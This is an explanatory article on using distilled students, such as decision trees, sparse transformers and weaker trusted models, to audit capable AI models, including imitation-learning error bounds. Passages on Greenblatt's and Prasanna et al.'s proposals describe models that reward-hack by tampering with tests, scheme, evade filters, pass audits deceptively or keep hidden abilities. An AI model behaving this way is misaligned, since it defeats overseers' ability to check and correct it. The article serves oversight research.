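# Distilling a capable AI model into an auditable one as a method of oversight, and where it fails

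## What it means to audit a model through a simpler copy

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly distil to save money. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, describes distillation in its issue brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) as a cheap way to move skills from a large model that needs a lot of computation into a smaller one with little loss of performance.

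The same procedure can be used for oversight. Nobody can check a large neural network by reading it, because its behaviour depends on a vast number of learned weights. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) write that proofs about such networks are typically very inefficient if not infeasible, whereas the rigid structure of a decision tree makes proofs easy. An overseer can therefore train a student that people are able to check, and audit it in place of the teacher, on the reasoning that the two act alike. The student may be a decision tree or a weaker AI model that the overseer already has grounds to trust. How much a clean audit is worth depends on which of the two models is then deployed.

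### An invented example: the payments agent

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, built on a large language model, to review payments to its suppliers. This example and its figures are invented. In one task, the agent goes through 200 payment requests in order. For each request, it reads the invoice, the supplier's record and any attached correspondence, then approves the payment or holds it for a person to check. Early decisions affect later ones, because an approved payment reduces the money left in the day's budget and a held payment can come back with a reminder attached.

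The company's auditors can see every decision, but they cannot tell how the agent would treat a request unlike any it has handled. They try to copy it into a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions such as "Is the amount above €10,000?" and "Did the supplier's bank details change in the past 30 days?" Every path ends in "approve" or "hold". A tree with a dozen questions fits on one page, and an auditor can follow all of its paths.

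The terms for tasks like this come from imitation learning, the study of how to train a model from demonstrations. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every situation. Both the agent and the tree are policies. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one run of a task. The horizon, H, is the number of steps in that sequence, so H = 200 for the payments task. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, use these definitions for robots and call the teacher the "expert"; other papers say "oracle" or "demonstrator". The definitions also fit language models. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) treats a language model as a policy whose actions are tokens, the words or word fragments it produces one at a time.

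### Choices and probabilities

A student can learn from the actions the teacher chose, or from the probabilities the teacher gave to all the available actions. If the payments agent approves one request with a probability of 99% and another with a probability of 55%, a record of its choices shows only two approvals, while a record of its probabilities also shows that the agent came close to holding the second request.

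In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) call the chosen answers "hard targets" and the probabilities "soft targets". They argue that soft targets are useful because the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers are informative. An image-recognition network may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than its chance of being a carrot, and the ratio reflects how the network generalises.

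Such small probabilities have almost no effect on training if the student simply tries to match them, so Hinton and colleagues flatten them. A network computes a score z for each possible answer and turns the scores into probabilities q by the formula

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the "temperature", is normally 1. Suppose the payments agent gives "approve" a score of 5 and "hold" a score of 0. At T = 1 the probability of a hold is about 0.7%. At T = 5 it is about 27%, large enough to shape what the student learns. The student trains at the same high temperature as the teacher and goes back to T = 1 when it is put to use.

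One of their experiments shows how much a student can learn from the teacher's probabilities. They trained a student to recognise handwritten digits after removing every 3 from its training set. The student at first answered "3" far too rarely. After they raised the single value controlling that tendency, which they tuned on the test set, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher assigned to images of other digits.

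Some overseers can't access these probabilities. Distillation is usually called white-box when the overseer has access to the teacher's probabilities or internal workings, and black-box when the overseer has access only to its outputs. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the standard method for a language model behind a commercial interface, which is to collect the teacher's written answers and train the student to produce them.

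### How close the copy is

Fidelity is the share of tested situations in which student and teacher choose the same action. It differs from accuracy, which is the share in which a model is right. A student that copies its teacher exactly, including the mistakes, has perfect fidelity even though it is sometimes wrong. If the auditors run the payments tree on 1,000 past requests and it matches the agent on 980, its fidelity is 98%. If new requests resemble the old ones, the tree and the agent will differ on about four decisions in a task of 200.

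A fidelity figure always applies to a particular set of cases. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) distinguishes fidelity on a given set of examples, which anyone can count, from fidelity under a probability distribution, the chance of agreement on a case drawn at random from some source. Neither number measures agreement on cases that the set leaves out or that the source rarely produces.

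A student may also be unable to match its teacher however long it trains. Espinosa-Dice and Choudhury's group divide the gap between the two into three parts: error from an imperfect search for the best student, error from having too few demonstrations, and error that remains because no student of the chosen type behaves exactly as the teacher does. Better algorithms and more computation cannot reduce the third. The problem is called realizable when this third error is zero, and the student is called misspecified when it is not. Their example of a misspecified student is a self-driving car that learns from human drivers but cannot recognise the hand gestures people exchange at intersections.

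Misspecification is normal when distillation is used for oversight. Auditors want a decision tree of a dozen questions because people can read one that small, but a tree that small can't exactly copy an agent whose decisions depend on fine combinations of many details. In a task with many steps, errors can also build up, because one early mistake may take the student into situations its training data did not cover.

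### Early history

The idea of copying a network to understand it is older than the word "distillation". In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1996) sought to produce a description that people could understand and that classified cases the same way as a given neural network. Their algorithm, TREPAN, queried the network and built a decision tree from its outputs. On four classification problems, including one that used heart disease data and one that used US Congress voting records, the trees had between 9 and 12 branching points on average and agreed with the network on 85.7% to 95.9% of cases (their "fidelity").

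Later work aimed instead to produce models that took less computation to run. In 2006 Cristian Bucilă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil introduced "model compression", in which one small network learns to imitate a large collection of models. Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, recall that the small networks had a thousand times fewer parameters and were often just as accurate. Hinton and his colleagues, who had the same aim, named the technique "distillation" in 2015. In speech recognition, their single distilled model kept more than 80% of the accuracy gained by averaging ten models.

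### One audit, two conclusions

Suppose the auditors have proved that the payments tree has no path that approves a payment of more than €10,000 to a supplier whose bank details changed in the past 30 days. That pattern is typical of fraud, and the company wants to be sure that such payments always go to a person.

The company can switch the agent off and let the tree decide. Only the tree then has to be safe, so faults in the agent no longer matter. Fidelity doesn't matter for this rule either, because the tree makes every decision and the proof covers the tree. Low fidelity may still reduce the quality of the work. The trees that Craven and Shavlik extracted were 1.4 to 3 percentage points less accurate than the networks they imitated, but 1 to 11 points more accurate than trees that a standard algorithm learned directly from the same data. Training a network first was therefore useful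 even for someone who planned to discard it.

Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* extends this use to students that are themselves AI models. It proposes training a weak model on trajectories from a powerful model that its developers distrust. The developers must be confident that the weak model is not seriously misaligned, meaning that it does not pursue aims they never intended. Because they can choose and filter the trajectories, they may be able to pass on the powerful model's skills without its bad tendencies. But some harmful trajectories may be too subtle for the filter to catch, and even if every trajectory looks harmless, the student may end up with much the same internal structure as the teacher. Confidence in the weak model before training is therefore not enough, and developers cannot check the trained student by reading it as they would a decision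 tree.

Alternatively, the company can keep using the agent, perhaps because the tree puts too many harmless payments on hold, and offer the audit of the tree as a reason to trust the agent. This conclusion needs far more support, because the proof about the tree applies to the agent only for requests on which the two agree. The auditors don't need the tree for requests in the test set, since they have the agent's decisions on record. They can learn something new from the tree only about untested requests, and for those they have to assume that the tree and the agent agree.

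The difficulty remains even when fidelity is high. Suppose the agent wrongly approves a fraudulent payment once in 5,000 requests, or once in 25 tasks. A tree that never makes this mistake but otherwise copies the agent exactly has a fidelity of 99.98%, and an audit of the tree would not reveal the mistake. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) objects to simplified copies on similar grounds. If a copy agrees with the original 90% of the time, a user who cannot tell which cases fall in the other 10% has no sound basis for trusting either model. A perfect copy would leave no reason to keep the original.

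Rudin's objection is strongest where the copy is poor and nobody knows why. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) tried the method on several risk scores. One was a simple score for weapon possession whose formula they knew. It gave three points for one circumstance of a police stop and one point each for two others. Their student, a model that adds up a readable contribution from each input, could match this formula exactly because the formula was also a sum of that kind. It recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave zero to everything else. They had less success with COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk that a person will be arrested again. None of their students, readable or more complex, got the typical error much below two points on a ten-point scale, so conclusions about COMPAS drawn from these copies are correspondingly weak.

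Even when a student matches all of a teacher's actions, an auditor cannot infer everything about the teacher from it. The payments agent might hold certain requests because of the supplier's country, while the tree reaches the same decisions using the currency. An auditor who read the tree would then get the wrong reason. *How do I fool you?* (2019) makes the general point that when inputs are correlated, a copy can reach perfect fidelity using entirely different inputs and fail to reflect problems in the original. Abilities that a model has but does not display are even harder to find this way. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) deals with models trained to stop showing an unwanted ability, which a few steps of further training can bring back. A fresh student trained on such a model's outputs learns the behaviour but not the hidden ability, so an audit of the student would not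 reveal that the teacher still has it.

An audit of the student can also uncover problems, and current safety research tries to make use of this. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) consider a powerful model that may be misaligned and able to recognise and pass its audits. They propose distilling it into a student too weak to do so. If the misalignment transfers, the student may be worse at hiding it, and the audit gives indirect evidence against the teacher. If only the skills transfer, the developers gain a more capable model that they can trust. The plan fails if the student acquires both the misalignment and enough skill to hide it. Prasanna and colleagues tested the two useful outcomes in separate experiments, but offer only a conceptual argument that one or the other is likely. A clean audit supports using the student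 but does not clear the teacher, whose misalignment may not have transferred.

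## Choosing the student, the claim and the access to the teacher

An overseer needs to decide which claim the audit should support before choosing a student. A student meant to replace the teacher may differ from it wherever that helps, but one used as evidence about the teacher has to copy its faults too. Outperforming the teacher would therefore make the student less useful as evidence.

The claim also has to concern the student's inputs. In the payments example, the auditors can prove their rule about large payments to suppliers with new bank details because the company's records include the amount and the date the details last changed. They can't do the same for "never approve a payment when the correspondence suggests that someone is impersonating the supplier". They would first need an impersonation detector to supply its output to the tree. The proof would then depend on the detector,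 which would probably be another neural network.

### Decision trees and short programs

A person can work out by hand what a small decision tree will do. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the ability to reproduce a single decision from the ability to read the entire policy. Nobody could read all of a tree with thousands of branches, but an auditor may find it easy to see why the tree approved a given invoice, because each decision uses only one path. To establish that the tree never approves a certain kind of payment, the auditor has to check every path, either by reading the whole tree or with software.

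Kohler and colleagues compared students by these standards without human testers. They rewrote every student as a plain Python program that runs one operation at a time. As proxies for human effort, they used the time the program took to produce an action for following one decision, and its size in bytes for reading the whole program. The teachers were publicly available neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. They covered 16 tasks: eight control problems such as balancing a pole on a cart, four simulated robots and four Atari games. The roughly 40,000 students were decision trees, "oblique" trees whose questions test a weighted sum of several inputs, linear formulas and very small neural networks.

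No kind of student was best everywhere. Small networks tended to earn the most reward on the control problems, and trees tended to earn the most on the Atari games. Trees took the least time per decision, but a small network could take up less space than a tree with a similar number of parameters. An overseer could therefore reasonably try a decision tree first, but it isn't a safe default.

How much capability students lost depended heavily on the task. They almost always matched their teachers on the control problems, but the average student fell short on the robots and the Atari games. The number of inputs mattered most. Some fairly readable students could play Pong, which has 20 inputs, but none could solve Seaquest, a submarine game with 180. The Atari tasks were also made easier by giving students a list of the objects on the screen instead of the raw picture. The payments agent reads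 invoices and letters of any length, so a tree will probably capture only the part of its work that depends on a few recorded facts.

Trees that perform well can also be too big to read. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) notes that extracted policies "often remain too large for reliable human understanding". The paper's own trees could grow to 1,024 leaves, the end points that give the action to take. A tree of that size contains 1,023 questions, about 85 times as many as the one-page payments tree, yet it was probably still too small for the harder tasks. On a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, the tree earned a reward of 5,023 against the teacher's 8,898, and on a walking robot it earned less than half the teacher's reward.

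On one task, landing a spacecraft, the tree far outscored its teacher, 233 points to 149. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the teacher had adapted too closely to its training. The higher score is welcome if the tree is going to fly the spacecraft, but it counts against using the tree as evidence about the teacher, because two policies with such different results must act differently in at least some situations. Equal scores wouldn't show that two policies act alike either, since there may be several ways to earn the same score.

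Ringer and Tokic then pruned the trees. Their most successful method runs the policy, counts how often each branch is used, removes the least-used branches and runs the policy again. A cut is kept only if the reward stays above a set minimum, and a log lets a reader see how each cut affected the reward. They reduced the pole-balancing tree to six leaves with no loss of performance. On a version of the landing task with continuous controls, the reward fell from 236 points at 1,024 leaves to 138 at 116, then rose to 206 at 32, just above the 200 points that count as solving the task. Results varied so much between landings that the recovery may be partly due to chance.

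Pruning by use can remove the rare behaviour that auditors are often looking for. Ringer and Tokic know that some rarely used branches are essential, and their floor protects a branch whose removal would lower the average reward, but not one that matters for safety and hardly affects the average. Suppose the agent approves one unusual kind of payment a few times a year and the original tree has copied this. Pruning may delete that branch. If the company is going to run the pruned tree, the auditors can check how it handles such payments and correct it. But if the company keeps the agent, the auditors would have lost the evidence they needed that the agent approves them.

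Neither study had people read the students. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that the number of leaves is an imperfect measure, since a larger tree with familiar questions may be easier to understand than a smaller one with obscure questions.

### Sparse networks with readable circuits

Trees are a poor fit for a teacher that works with language. Another option is to keep the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, but simplify its internals. An ordinary "dense" transformer uses nearly all its weights, spreads a single concept over many neurons, and uses each neuron in many unrelated computations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI in which most weights are zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network. In their sparsest models,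 about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had only a few connections to trace.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks, each a choice between two continuations. One task was to close quoted text with the matching single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many parts of the network as they could while keeping performance at a target level, and called what was left a circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models of similar ability. When they disabled only the parts in a circuit, performance on its task collapsed, which is good evidence that they had found the parts responsible.

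The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later component finds the opening mark and copies its type to the place where the closing mark belongs. "Auditable" therefore means that a researcher can explain the mechanism behind a particular behaviour, not that anyone can yet list everything the model will do.

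Researchers can use explanations of this kind to predict failures. Gao and colleagues found that their model tracked how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Inspecting a readable model therefore revealed a flaw in models that nobody had inspected, although this is only one example and the dense models were not the readable model's teachers.

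The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to interpret a leading model fully in this way or to train a sparse model that matches one. They had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Human effort is also a limit, since each of the three circuits they explained by hand took a researcher about a day, even though they chose circuits that looked simple.

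A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined whether people can explain single weights, and not only selected circuits. It covered Gao and colleagues' coding model, a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and an ordinary dense model for comparison. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had an individual explanation, far more than in the dense ones. This matters for auditing because a claim that a network never does something concerns the whole network, including parts outside any circuit studied so far. Sparse models still take a lot of compute to train.

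#### Linking the student to a dense teacher

Most of these sparse models were not students at all, since they learned directly from code. To study an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations, the intermediate values that a network computes on the way to its output. There is a bridge before each main step of the computation. Training imposes two requirements:

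- Each bridge must predict the sparse model's activations from the dense model's, and the reverse.
- A mixed run, which crosses from one model to the other partway through, must end with nearly the same output probabilities as the dense model alone.

A stricter form of distillation requires the student to match the teacher's intermediate steps as well as its answers, because a student may match all the teacher's decisions for different reasons. A researcher can also test the match by changing something in the student and checking whether the teacher reacts as expected. Gao and colleagues took a text that opened with a double quotation mark and altered the record of the mark's type in the sparse model, the student. When they carried the change across the bridge to the dense model, the teacher, it became much more likely to produce a single mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should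 end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

A bridged student offers more direct evidence about its teacher than any other student described here, but the results so far are preliminary, and the two tests used models with only four layers. Training the student on a narrow set of situations, such as those in which a model might deceive someone or refuse a request, would lower the cost.

#### Verified code

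In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed a more ambitious approach. AI tools would extract what a neural network has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code and prove that the code meets a specification. People would not need to understand the code or the proof, because a simple program can check even a proof that was hard to find. The proof would support the strong claim that the code meets the specification on every input.

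The extraction step is still far from this goal for large language models. Gao and colleagues could explain circuits that handle things like quotation marks and brackets, but they acknowledge that more capable models may do complex work in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Someone also has to write the specification. Kohler and colleagues describe designing checks that cover every risk as an open problem, although they worked on tasks as simple as landing a spacecraft.

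### A weaker model that its developers trust

When the student is an ordinary language model, nobody can read it. It is auditable only in the sense that its developers have other grounds for trusting it, such as how they trained it and how it behaves in tests. But it can keep far more of the teacher's ability than a decision tree or a sparse network can.

Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 proposal at Redwood Research to train a weak model on a distrusted model's trajectories is the most developed plan of this kind. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make it good at tasks such as programming. Greenblatt thinks that today's base models, and ones not much more powerful, are unlikely to have coherent aims of their own, so if something goes badly wrong, it probably happens during reinforcement learning. In the proposal's central case, the developers would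 therefore collect trajectories in which the finished model shows the skills they need, and train the original base model to imitate them. The student is called "weak" because it starts out less capable, but it can be as large as the teacher, and the plan is for it to recover nearly all of the teacher's ability.

The developers have more control over this data than they had over the original training. To create a new ability, they have to use whatever tasks teach it best, even if those tasks also teach bad habits. Once a model has the ability, they can have it produce trajectories on any tasks they like.

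Greenblatt illustrates this with reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating, for example by tampering with the tests that check its code. Suppose a model learns to do this often in training and, as a result, starts scheming against its developers more generally. The developers could train it to stop cheating on one set of tasks. That may not remove the scheming, but it would give them tasks on which the model works honestly. They would distil from those tasks and filter out any remaining cheating. If the model schemed only because training had rewarded cheating, the student would not have that reason to scheme.

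Filtering the original training data is harder than filtering distillation data. A large share of the original trajectories may involve some cheating but still teach useful skills, so discarding them all would remove a lot of useful training. Reinforcement learning also rewards any cheating the filter misses, so the model learns to evade the filter. Distillation doesn't reward evasion in this way, so its filter doesn't need to be as reliable.

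Greenblatt also has a more speculative hope. The student may learn to predict how a scheming model would act without becoming one consistent schemer. It might instead behave like a mixture of schemers, some with poor strategies that the developers could catch. Further training on the behaviour of people or of a trusted model might remove the imitation of a schemer altogether, and a little reinforcement learning could then restore the skill lost in that training. Greenblatt accepts that this last step could also bring the scheming back.

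The proposal is appealing in large part because distillation takes little computation. The student learns from finished examples, whereas reinforcement learning has to discover successful behaviour by trial and error. Greenblatt expects that distilling the results of reinforcement learning back into the base model will take very little computation compared with the reinforcement learning. The saving is less certain for abilities that come from the initial training on text. Greenblatt doubts, for instance, that anyone could reproduce the base model of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with a fifth of the computation used to train it. The saving may also shrink if future models reason in internal values that people can't read, because the trajectories would then show less of how the teacher reached its answers.

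Because each distillation takes little compute, developers could repeat it with different data. They could leave out one group of trajectories and compare the new student with the previous one to learn which data cause a given behaviour. They could also leave out dangerous knowledge that the student does not need. Greenblatt rates distillation-based methods as only "mildly to moderately promising" and finds it hard to judge how well they would work.

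A study of political censorship gives the proposal modest support. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), who work for CTGT, a company that offers AI for finance, used the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to American models. The teacher scored 45 points higher for censorship on questions sensitive in China than on matched questions about other matters. The students improved at financial reasoning, while their censorship stayed at the level of the original American base model. However, a model trained on its own outputs reached the same score as one taught by DeepSeek, so the improvement may have owed little to the teacher. Greenblatt's plan depends on passing on skills that the student could not easily have acquired by itself.

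Greenblatt deliberately leaves out methods that copy a teacher's internal workings, because they would lose many of the safety advantages of distillation. Bridges copy those workings. An overseer has reason to make the student's internals as similar as possible to the teacher's when seeking evidence about the teacher, but to keep them different when seeking a safe replacement, so one student is unlikely to serve both purposes well.

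### What the developer lets the auditor use

The choice of student also depends on access to the teacher. For a decision tree, auditors need only the teacher's actions and the situations it took them in, though probabilities help. For a bridged sparse network, they need the teacher's activations, which in practice requires access to its weights. Greenblatt's plan requires the original base model and a very large number of trajectories. A developer has all of this for its own models, but an outside auditor often has only black-box access.

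Reasoning traces, the working a language model writes out before it answers, fall in between. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says they can reveal information withheld from the final answer. That makes them valuable to auditors and to anyone who wants to copy the model. The Frontier Model Forum calls them a prime target for unauthorised distillation and warns that copiers may reproduce a model's capabilities without its safety measures.

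OpenAI shows users only summaries of the reasoning traces. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes its defences and an experiment on how much the full traces help a student. OpenAI trained two copies of the same model on a stronger model's programming and defensive security work, one with summaries of the reasoning and the other with the full text. A news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), gives the results. After some further reinforcement learning, and when allowed the most reasoning, the student with full traces scored 36.0% on a test of exploiting software flaws, against 26.2% for the student with summaries. On another security test the scores were 38.4% and 30.6%. When allowed only a little reasoning, the student with full traces did worse on the first test, scoring 13.6% against 18.0%.

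The experiment measured skill rather than fidelity, so it does not show how well either student would represent its teacher in an audit. But it suggests that a student trained on summaries may lack some of the teacher's abilities. An auditor who tested such a student for dangerous skills could therefore underestimate the teacher's.

OpenAI has also made full traces much harder to obtain. In its own tests, attempts to extract the reasoning behind earlier questions succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic announced similar measures in October 2026, according to 日本時事新聞. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) studies another kind of defence, which alters reasoning traces so that students learn less from them. If a developer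 used such a method without telling the auditor, the auditor could mistake its effects for a limitation of the student or a trait of the teacher.

Usage rules are a further obstacle. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect the day OpenAI published its defences. According to 日本時事新聞, they forbid using OpenAI's models or outputs to build an AI system that would substitute for OpenAI's own, even on someone else's behalf, and they forbid attempts to extract protected reasoning. The ban appears to cover a student meant to replace the teacher, but it is less clear whether it covers one built only to study the teacher. OpenAI also looks for coordinated activity across accounts and acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, so an auditor who sent many systematic questions without an agreement might lose access.

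Developers have good reason to limit copying, but the limits also weaken ordinary oversight. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that reasoning traces, though not always reliable, are often the first sign that an autonomous system is going wrong. Outside auditors who want more than a model's answers will probably need the developer's cooperation. They would need permission to train a student, access to full traces or probabilities, and an assurance that nobody has altered the outputs, all covered by an agreement with the developer.

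The table compares the students by what they can support under the best conditions yet demonstrated or, for the last two rows, proposed.

| Student | What people can check | Main cost | Claim if the student replaces the teacher | Claim about a teacher that stays in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decision tree or short program | Every path, by reading | Fails on tasks with many inputs or free text | The student obeys a stated rule on all inputs | The teacher probably obeys the rule where tests show close agreement |
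| Large decision tree | Single decisions by hand; the whole tree only with software | Too big to read, and may still fall short of the teacher | The same, if software can check the rule | The same; pruning may remove rare behaviour |
| Sparse network trained on its own | The mechanism behind selected behaviours | 100 to 1,000 times the computation of a dense model | The student performs a simple task by a known mechanism | Suggestions about what to test in dense models |
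| Sparse network bridged to the teacher | The same, plus whether changes carry over to the teacher | The same, plus access to the teacher's internals | Little reason to use it this way | The teacher uses a similar mechanism on the narrow tasks tested |
| Trusted weaker language model | Its origin, its training data and its behaviour in tests | Nobody can read it | The student is less likely than the teacher to be misaligned | Very little from a clean result; a bad result is a reason to investigate |
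| Verified code | A proof, by computer | Nobody can yet extract it from a large language model | The code meets its specification on all inputs | None without separate evidence that the teacher and the code agree |

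## Training on recorded demonstrations and how errors grow

The simplest way to train a student is behaviour cloning. The overseer records the teacher at work, treats every recorded step as a separate example, and trains the student to predict the teacher's action from the situation. The overseer doesn't run the student during training or query the teacher again. The payments auditors could use the logs they already have, and 1,000 recorded tasks of 200 requests each would give them 200,000 examples.

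*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) traces the approach to Dean Pomerleau, who in the late 1980s trained a small neural network to steer a vehicle from camera images. It also describes a later attempt to copy a person's driving in a racing video game. The student was a linear formula that turned the screen image into a steering angle. It predicted the person's steering about as well on recordings kept out of training as on the training data, but it still failed three or four times per lap. More recordings didn't solve the problem.

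The student's actions affected what it saw next. A small steering error moved the car toward the edge of the road, where the person had rarely driven. The student had few examples to learn from there, so it was more likely to make another error. Ordinary tests of a predictor miss these compounding errors because they assume that one prediction has no effect on the next case.

### The quadratic bound

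In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a limit on the damage, which grows with the square of the horizon. Let ε be the student's error rate on the teacher's runs, meaning the average chance per step that it picks a different action from the teacher. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost of a run. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

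J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + H²ε

To see why, imagine that the student and the teacher each work through the same task, with the same luck.

1. Until the student first departs from the teacher, both face the same situations. The chance that the first departure comes at step h is therefore at most ε_h, the student's error rate at that step on the teacher's runs.
2. After a departure, the training data no longer offer any assurance. At worst, the student loses 1 at that step and at every later one, which makes H − h + 1 in total.
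3. The expected loss is therefore at most the sum of ε_h × (H − h + 1) over all steps. Since H − h + 1 is never more than H, the loss is at most H times the sum of the error rates.
4. The error rates add up to Hε, so the loss is at most H × Hε = H²ε.

With H = 200 and ε = 0.1%, the bound for the payments tree is 40 requests per task. If the error rate is the same at every step, the chance that the tree has gone wrong by step h is 1 − 0.999^h. Adding this up over 200 steps gives a more exact expected loss of about 19 spoilt requests per task. This loss falls entirely on about 18% of tasks, which lose about 104 requests each, while the other 82% go perfectly.

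Now suppose that each mistake affects only five steps before the task returns to normal. The expected loss is 200 × 0.001 × 5, or about one request. In both cases the tree's fidelity on the agent's runs is 99.9%, so the auditors can't tell from that figure alone which case they are in. Bagnell suggests thinking of H as an "effective" horizon, the length of time over which one mistake can do damage. A wrongly approved payment that uses up the day's budget could affect every later request, while a wrongly held one might only lead to a reminder soon afterwards.

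Errors do grow quadratically in some tasks. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a student learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but later must use its own previous prediction. With H = 200 and ε = 0.1%, their formula gives about 18 wrong items, compared with 0.2 if mistakes had no effect on each other.

Ross and colleagues also proved a better bound, uHε, which requires ε to be the error rate on the student's own runs. Here u is the largest loss that a single departure can cause if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. The proof replaces the teacher with the student one step at a time. Each of the H replacements adds a loss of at most u times the chance that the two disagree at that step. If u is 5, the payments tree again loses at most one request per task.

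This bound is small when the teacher can recover quickly from a mistake. But that ability doesn't help a student that has never seen the teacher recover, and a good teacher's recordings contain few mistakes. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger, addresses this by asking the teacher what it would do in the situations the student reaches.

### When the horizon drops out

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that behaviour cloning can do much better than the quadratic bound suggests. They studied students trained with log loss, the standard loss for training language models. If the student gives probability p to the action the teacher took, the penalty for that step is log(1/p). The student is trained to minimise the total penalty over all recorded steps.

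Their result concerns whole trajectories. Let P(τ) be the probability that the teacher produces trajectory τ, and Q(τ) the probability that the student does. The squared Hellinger distance between them is

D² = Σ_τ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))²

It is 0 if the two produce every trajectory with the same probability, and 2 if they have no trajectory in common. Suppose the overseer chooses from a finite class of possible students, |Π| in number, and that one of them is an exact copy of the teacher. With n recorded trajectories, the chosen student satisfies

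D² ≤ 2 log(|Π| / δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. The horizon does not appear in the formula.

This is because minimising log loss is equivalent to maximum likelihood, which chooses the candidate that makes the data most probable. A trajectory's probability is the product of the probabilities of its actions, which depend on the policy, and the probabilities of the situations that follow, which depend on the world. The world's probabilities are the same for every student, so minimising log loss selects the student that makes the recorded trajectories, taken whole, most probable. Each trajectory counts as one observation, however many steps it has.

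The formula then follows from a classical argument. If a wrong student is at squared distance D² from the teacher, then the average of √(Q(τ)/P(τ)) over the teacher's trajectories is 1 − D²/2. The average of the product over n independent trajectories is therefore (1 − D²/2)^n, which is at most exp(−nD²/2). The same bound applies to the chance that this student assigns the records at least as high a probability as the teacher does. There are at most |Π| wrong students, so the chance that any student at that distance or further does so is at most |Π| exp(−nD²/2). Setting this equal to δ and solving for D² gives the formula. The argument requires the teacher's exact copy to be among the candidates, because otherwise the winning student need not assign the records as high a probability as the teacher does.

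For a teacher that always takes the same action in the same situation, Foster and colleagues proved that the student's expected loss is at most 4R × D², where R is the maximum reward for a run. If only the success of the whole task counts, R is 1 and the bound doesn't grow with the horizon, H. If every request counts separately, R equals H and the bound grows in proportion to H rather than H².

This is consistent with the older result. An error rate of 0.1% over 200 steps could mean that 20% of runs contain one mistake each, or that 0.1% of runs are wrong at every step. The older argument has to allow for the first possibility. Foster and colleagues instead limit the share of runs that contain any disagreement between teacher and student. That share is the same whichever of them is acting, because the runs are identical until the first disagreement.

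Suppose the auditors consider every payments tree with 12 questions, each taken from a list of 100. There are about 1.7 × 10³³ such trees, but the natural logarithm of their number is about 77. With 10,000 recorded tasks and δ = 5%, D² is at most 0.016. If the company cares only whether whole tasks succeed, its success rate would then fall by at most about 6 percentage points, whether a task has 200 requests or 2,000.

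The guarantee weakens in two common situations. If the student uses a separate rule for each step, log |Π| grows with the horizon, and the quadratic growth can return. Using one tree for all requests avoids this. If the teacher chooses its actions partly at random, as language models usually do, the bound on the loss shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n. The number of trajectories needed may then grow with H² again when every step contributes to the score.

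Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. After they adjusted for the larger total reward in longer tasks, the gap between student and teacher didn't grow with the horizon. In a simplified test on text generation, the horizon also made little difference, though the results were less clear.

### What a misspecified student loses

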